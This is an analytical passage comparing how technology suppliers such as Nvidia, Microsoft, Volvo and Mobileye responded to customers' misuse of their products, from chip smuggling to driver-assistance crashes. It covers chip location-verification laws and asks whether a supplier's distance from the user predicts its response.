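In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their processors and can show which country the processors are in. The software could help an honest customer find missing machines, but a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia has also rejected built-in switches that would let somebody disable a chip remotely, arguing in August 2025 that hackers could exploit them. That security argument is serious, but leaving out the switches also means that nobody can later blame Nvidia for failing to use them.

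Congress may remove part of that choice. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require exported advanced chips to have location verification, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over chip sales abroad. Both bills have bipartisan support. Public anger about smuggling adds to the pressure for such laws, and a criminal investigation keeps the story in the news. Nobody can therefore tell how much of Nvidia's response comes from concern for its reputation and how much from fear of the law.

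### Whether distance predicts distancing

These firms differed in what they could observe, what they could still do and how much they depended on the customer.

| Supplier and customer | What the supplier could observe | What it could still do | Customer's share of its business | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Israeli ministry | Storage volumes, bills and its own emails | Disable subscriptions | About 0.04% for Unit 8200 | Found no evidence, then cut off some services |
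| Volvo, Uber | The car but not Uber's software | Adapt the car or stop selling it | A little over 1% | Helped to restore automatic braking |
| Velodyne, Uber | What its sensor could detect | Stop selling sensors | Not public | Said its part worked |
| Mobileye, Tesla | How Tesla let drivers use Autopilot | Withhold chips | Small | Said it warned Tesla, then left after a death |
| Nvidia, Megaspeed | Some of the boxes | Refuse further orders | Probably a few percent at most | Denied smuggling, later stopped selling |

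A supplier's distance from the user poorly predicts how it responds. Nvidia is further from the user than Velodyne was, yet it inspected a customer and stopped selling to it. Mobileye was a component maker in both crashes, but it did no more than defend its part after one and cut ties with the carmaker after the other.

The companies' responses depended more on what each could control. Aptiv and Mobileye could offer little beyond a public explanation, because their system was switched off in the Uber car. Volvo could change the car, and it did. Microsoft and Nvidia could refuse service, and both eventually did, Microsoft after journalists supplied evidence and Nvidia after a customer obstructed its inspectors. But refusing service protects the public only if the customer cannot get the same thing elsewhere. Israel's defence ministry could turn to Amazon and Google, and Tesla could turn to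 Nvidia. Megaspeed has fewer alternatives because Nvidia makes most of the world's AI processors, although Megaspeed could try to buy them through another company.

The effect of a supplier's financial dependence on a customer is harder to judge, because none of these customers is known to have provided more than a small part of its supplier's revenue. The cases show that a supplier will sometimes drop a customer it can easily afford to lose. A harder test would be whether a cloud host would drop an AI company that provides a tenth of its revenue after learning that the company's product is hurting people.
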